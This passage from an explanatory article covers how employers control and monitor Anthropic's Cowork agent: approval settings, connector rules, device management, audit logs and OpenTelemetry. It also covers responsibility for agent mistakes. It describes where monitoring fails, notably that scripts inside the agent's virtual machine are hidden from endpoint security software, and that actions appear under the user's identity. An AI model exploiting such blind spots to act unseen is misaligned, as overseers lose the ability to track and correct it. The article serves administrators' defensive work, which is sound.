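An employer might turn Auto off as a precaution, but this may not make anyone safer. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the professional testers did. Turning Auto off makes more sense for a small team that handles sensitive files and actually reads its approval prompts.

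The rules for connectors are stricter. By default, employees have to approve a connector tool that changes things, such as one that sends email, separately for each task. They can't approve it permanently, and Cowork ignores any permanent approvals they saved earlier. This is a good default because it stops one approval from covering every email the agent sends for months.

Cowork exempts a read-only tool from approval only if the connector labels it as read-only, and most connectors that companies build themselves don't have these labels. An employee may therefore have to approve every lookup in the company's own database, which adds to approval fatigue. Companies should add the labels before giving their connectors to staff.

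Employers can also block add-on programs on the computer itself, using device management software that configures employees' computers remotely. Anthropic provides one setting that turns off local MCP servers and another that blocks desktop extensions. The first setting is probably one of the most useful controls for protecting files, because the folder limit doesn't confine local MCP servers.

Owners can choose which plugins employees see, and can make a plugin compulsory so that employees can't remove it. They can turn off web search, the browser built into the desktop app, or Claude's access to Chrome. They can't currently stop employees from creating projects, which are workspaces with their own files, instructions and memory.

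Anthropic's help article for these plans advises users to avoid giving Claude access to files with sensitive information, but it doesn't offer a setting to restrict folder access. An employer can make this advice easier to follow by setting up a separate folder for work with agents and asking staff to put copies of files in it.

Changes to the network settings take effect only in new sessions. If an owner removes a file-sharing site from the permitted list because of a suspected leak, sessions already running can still contact the site. The owner would also have to tell employees to stop their current tasks.

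### Why a virtual machine hides activity

Many companies install security software on employees' computers that monitors which programs run, which files they open and which addresses they contact. This software, called endpoint detection and response (EDR), can alert the security team if, for example, an unfamiliar program starts opening hundreds of documents.

EDR software normally gets this information from the computer's own operating system, but a script in a virtual machine makes its requests to the virtual machine's operating system instead. Security software outside the virtual machine can detect that it is running, but not the individual programs in it. If a script renames 600 files in a connected folder, the software might detect the changed names on the disk without being able to determine which script changed them or why.

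The isolation that protects the computer from the agent's code also hides that code from the people who manage the computer. In June 2026, Anthropic said that this was by design and that companies that depend on monitoring such code should consider this before adopting Cowork.

By late November, Anthropic offered a partial solution by letting companies run their EDR software inside the virtual machine on a Mac or Windows computer, where it reports to the security team as usual. The feature is still in beta and doesn't cover cloud sessions.

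In June, Anthropic's audit logs, data exports and Compliance API (which lets a company's own software retrieve records) did not cover Cowork activity. The Compliance API now includes Cowork sessions. Workplace or university guidance that still describes Cowork as excluded from the API is out of date, although it may have been correct when written.

| | Local session | Cloud session |
| --- | --- | --- |
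| Where the history is | On the employee's computer | In the employee's Claude account |
| Compliance API | Enterprise administrators can retrieve sessions but can't yet delete them | Includes these sessions |
| EDR software in the sandbox | In beta on Mac and Windows | Not available |

Local sessions are awkward for companies with strict data retention rules. Anthropic's standard retention periods don't apply to the conversation history stored on an employee's computer, and administrators can't delete that history centrally. If a company removes a client's file from its own systems, a conversation about the file could remain on an employee's laptop.

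Owners can also stream Cowork events to the company's monitoring system, using a common standard called OpenTelemetry. The events include the tools Claude used, the files it accessed and the approvals people gave. Anthropic warns that the event stream doesn't replace audit logs for compliance.

These records help people work out what happened, such as which folder a script changed on a Friday evening. They can't bring the files back, and someone has to read them. They show that an employee clicked "Allow", but not whether the employee understood the request.

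### Who answers for a mistake

That click matters when something goes wrong, because Anthropic holds users responsible for what Claude does on their behalf. This is partly reasonable, since the user picks the folder, writes the request and knows which files are irreplaceable, while Anthropic can't know whether a request to "clean up" was meant to include tax returns.

The objection is that users often can't assess what they are responsible for, as Anthropic accepts for individual commands. For example, it is hard to see what Davidov should have noticed when he approved the deletion of temporary files.

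It seems fairer to divide responsibility by who could have prevented the mistake. Users can reasonably answer for connecting a folder of passport scans, or for sending an email they had the chance to read. The agent's maker should answer for what a click permits, how clearly it explains this in the prompt, and how much a wrong command can affect. Apple's October notice supports part of this view, because in it Apple criticised developers for how they used a permission that users had formally granted.

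New warnings could also shift blame towards users. After someone has confirmed every item on Apple's screen and typed a password, a developer can argue much more convincingly that the user knew what they were agreeing to. That argument is reasonable if the user had a real choice, but less so if the agent's setup instructions told them to grant Full Disk Access and the app didn't work properly with access to a single folder.

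Employers should take on some of the responsibility. An employee who can't remove a compulsory plugin shouldn't be held responsible for the choice to use it. If the company leaves Auto on and tells everyone to use it, it has also accepted that the check will sometimes miss things.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether the user or the agent did something, because agents often act under the user's identity. When Claude uses a browser in Cowork, the website receives traffic from the user's own device, even if the user is directing the session from a phone. If Claude orders the wrong item, the shop's records will probably show an ordinary order from the user.

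A separate account for the agent would make its actions easier to identify, at least on the computer. Without one, an employee who has to explain a missing file depends on the session history and any events the company collected. Home users have only the session history and whatever they asked the agent to write down.
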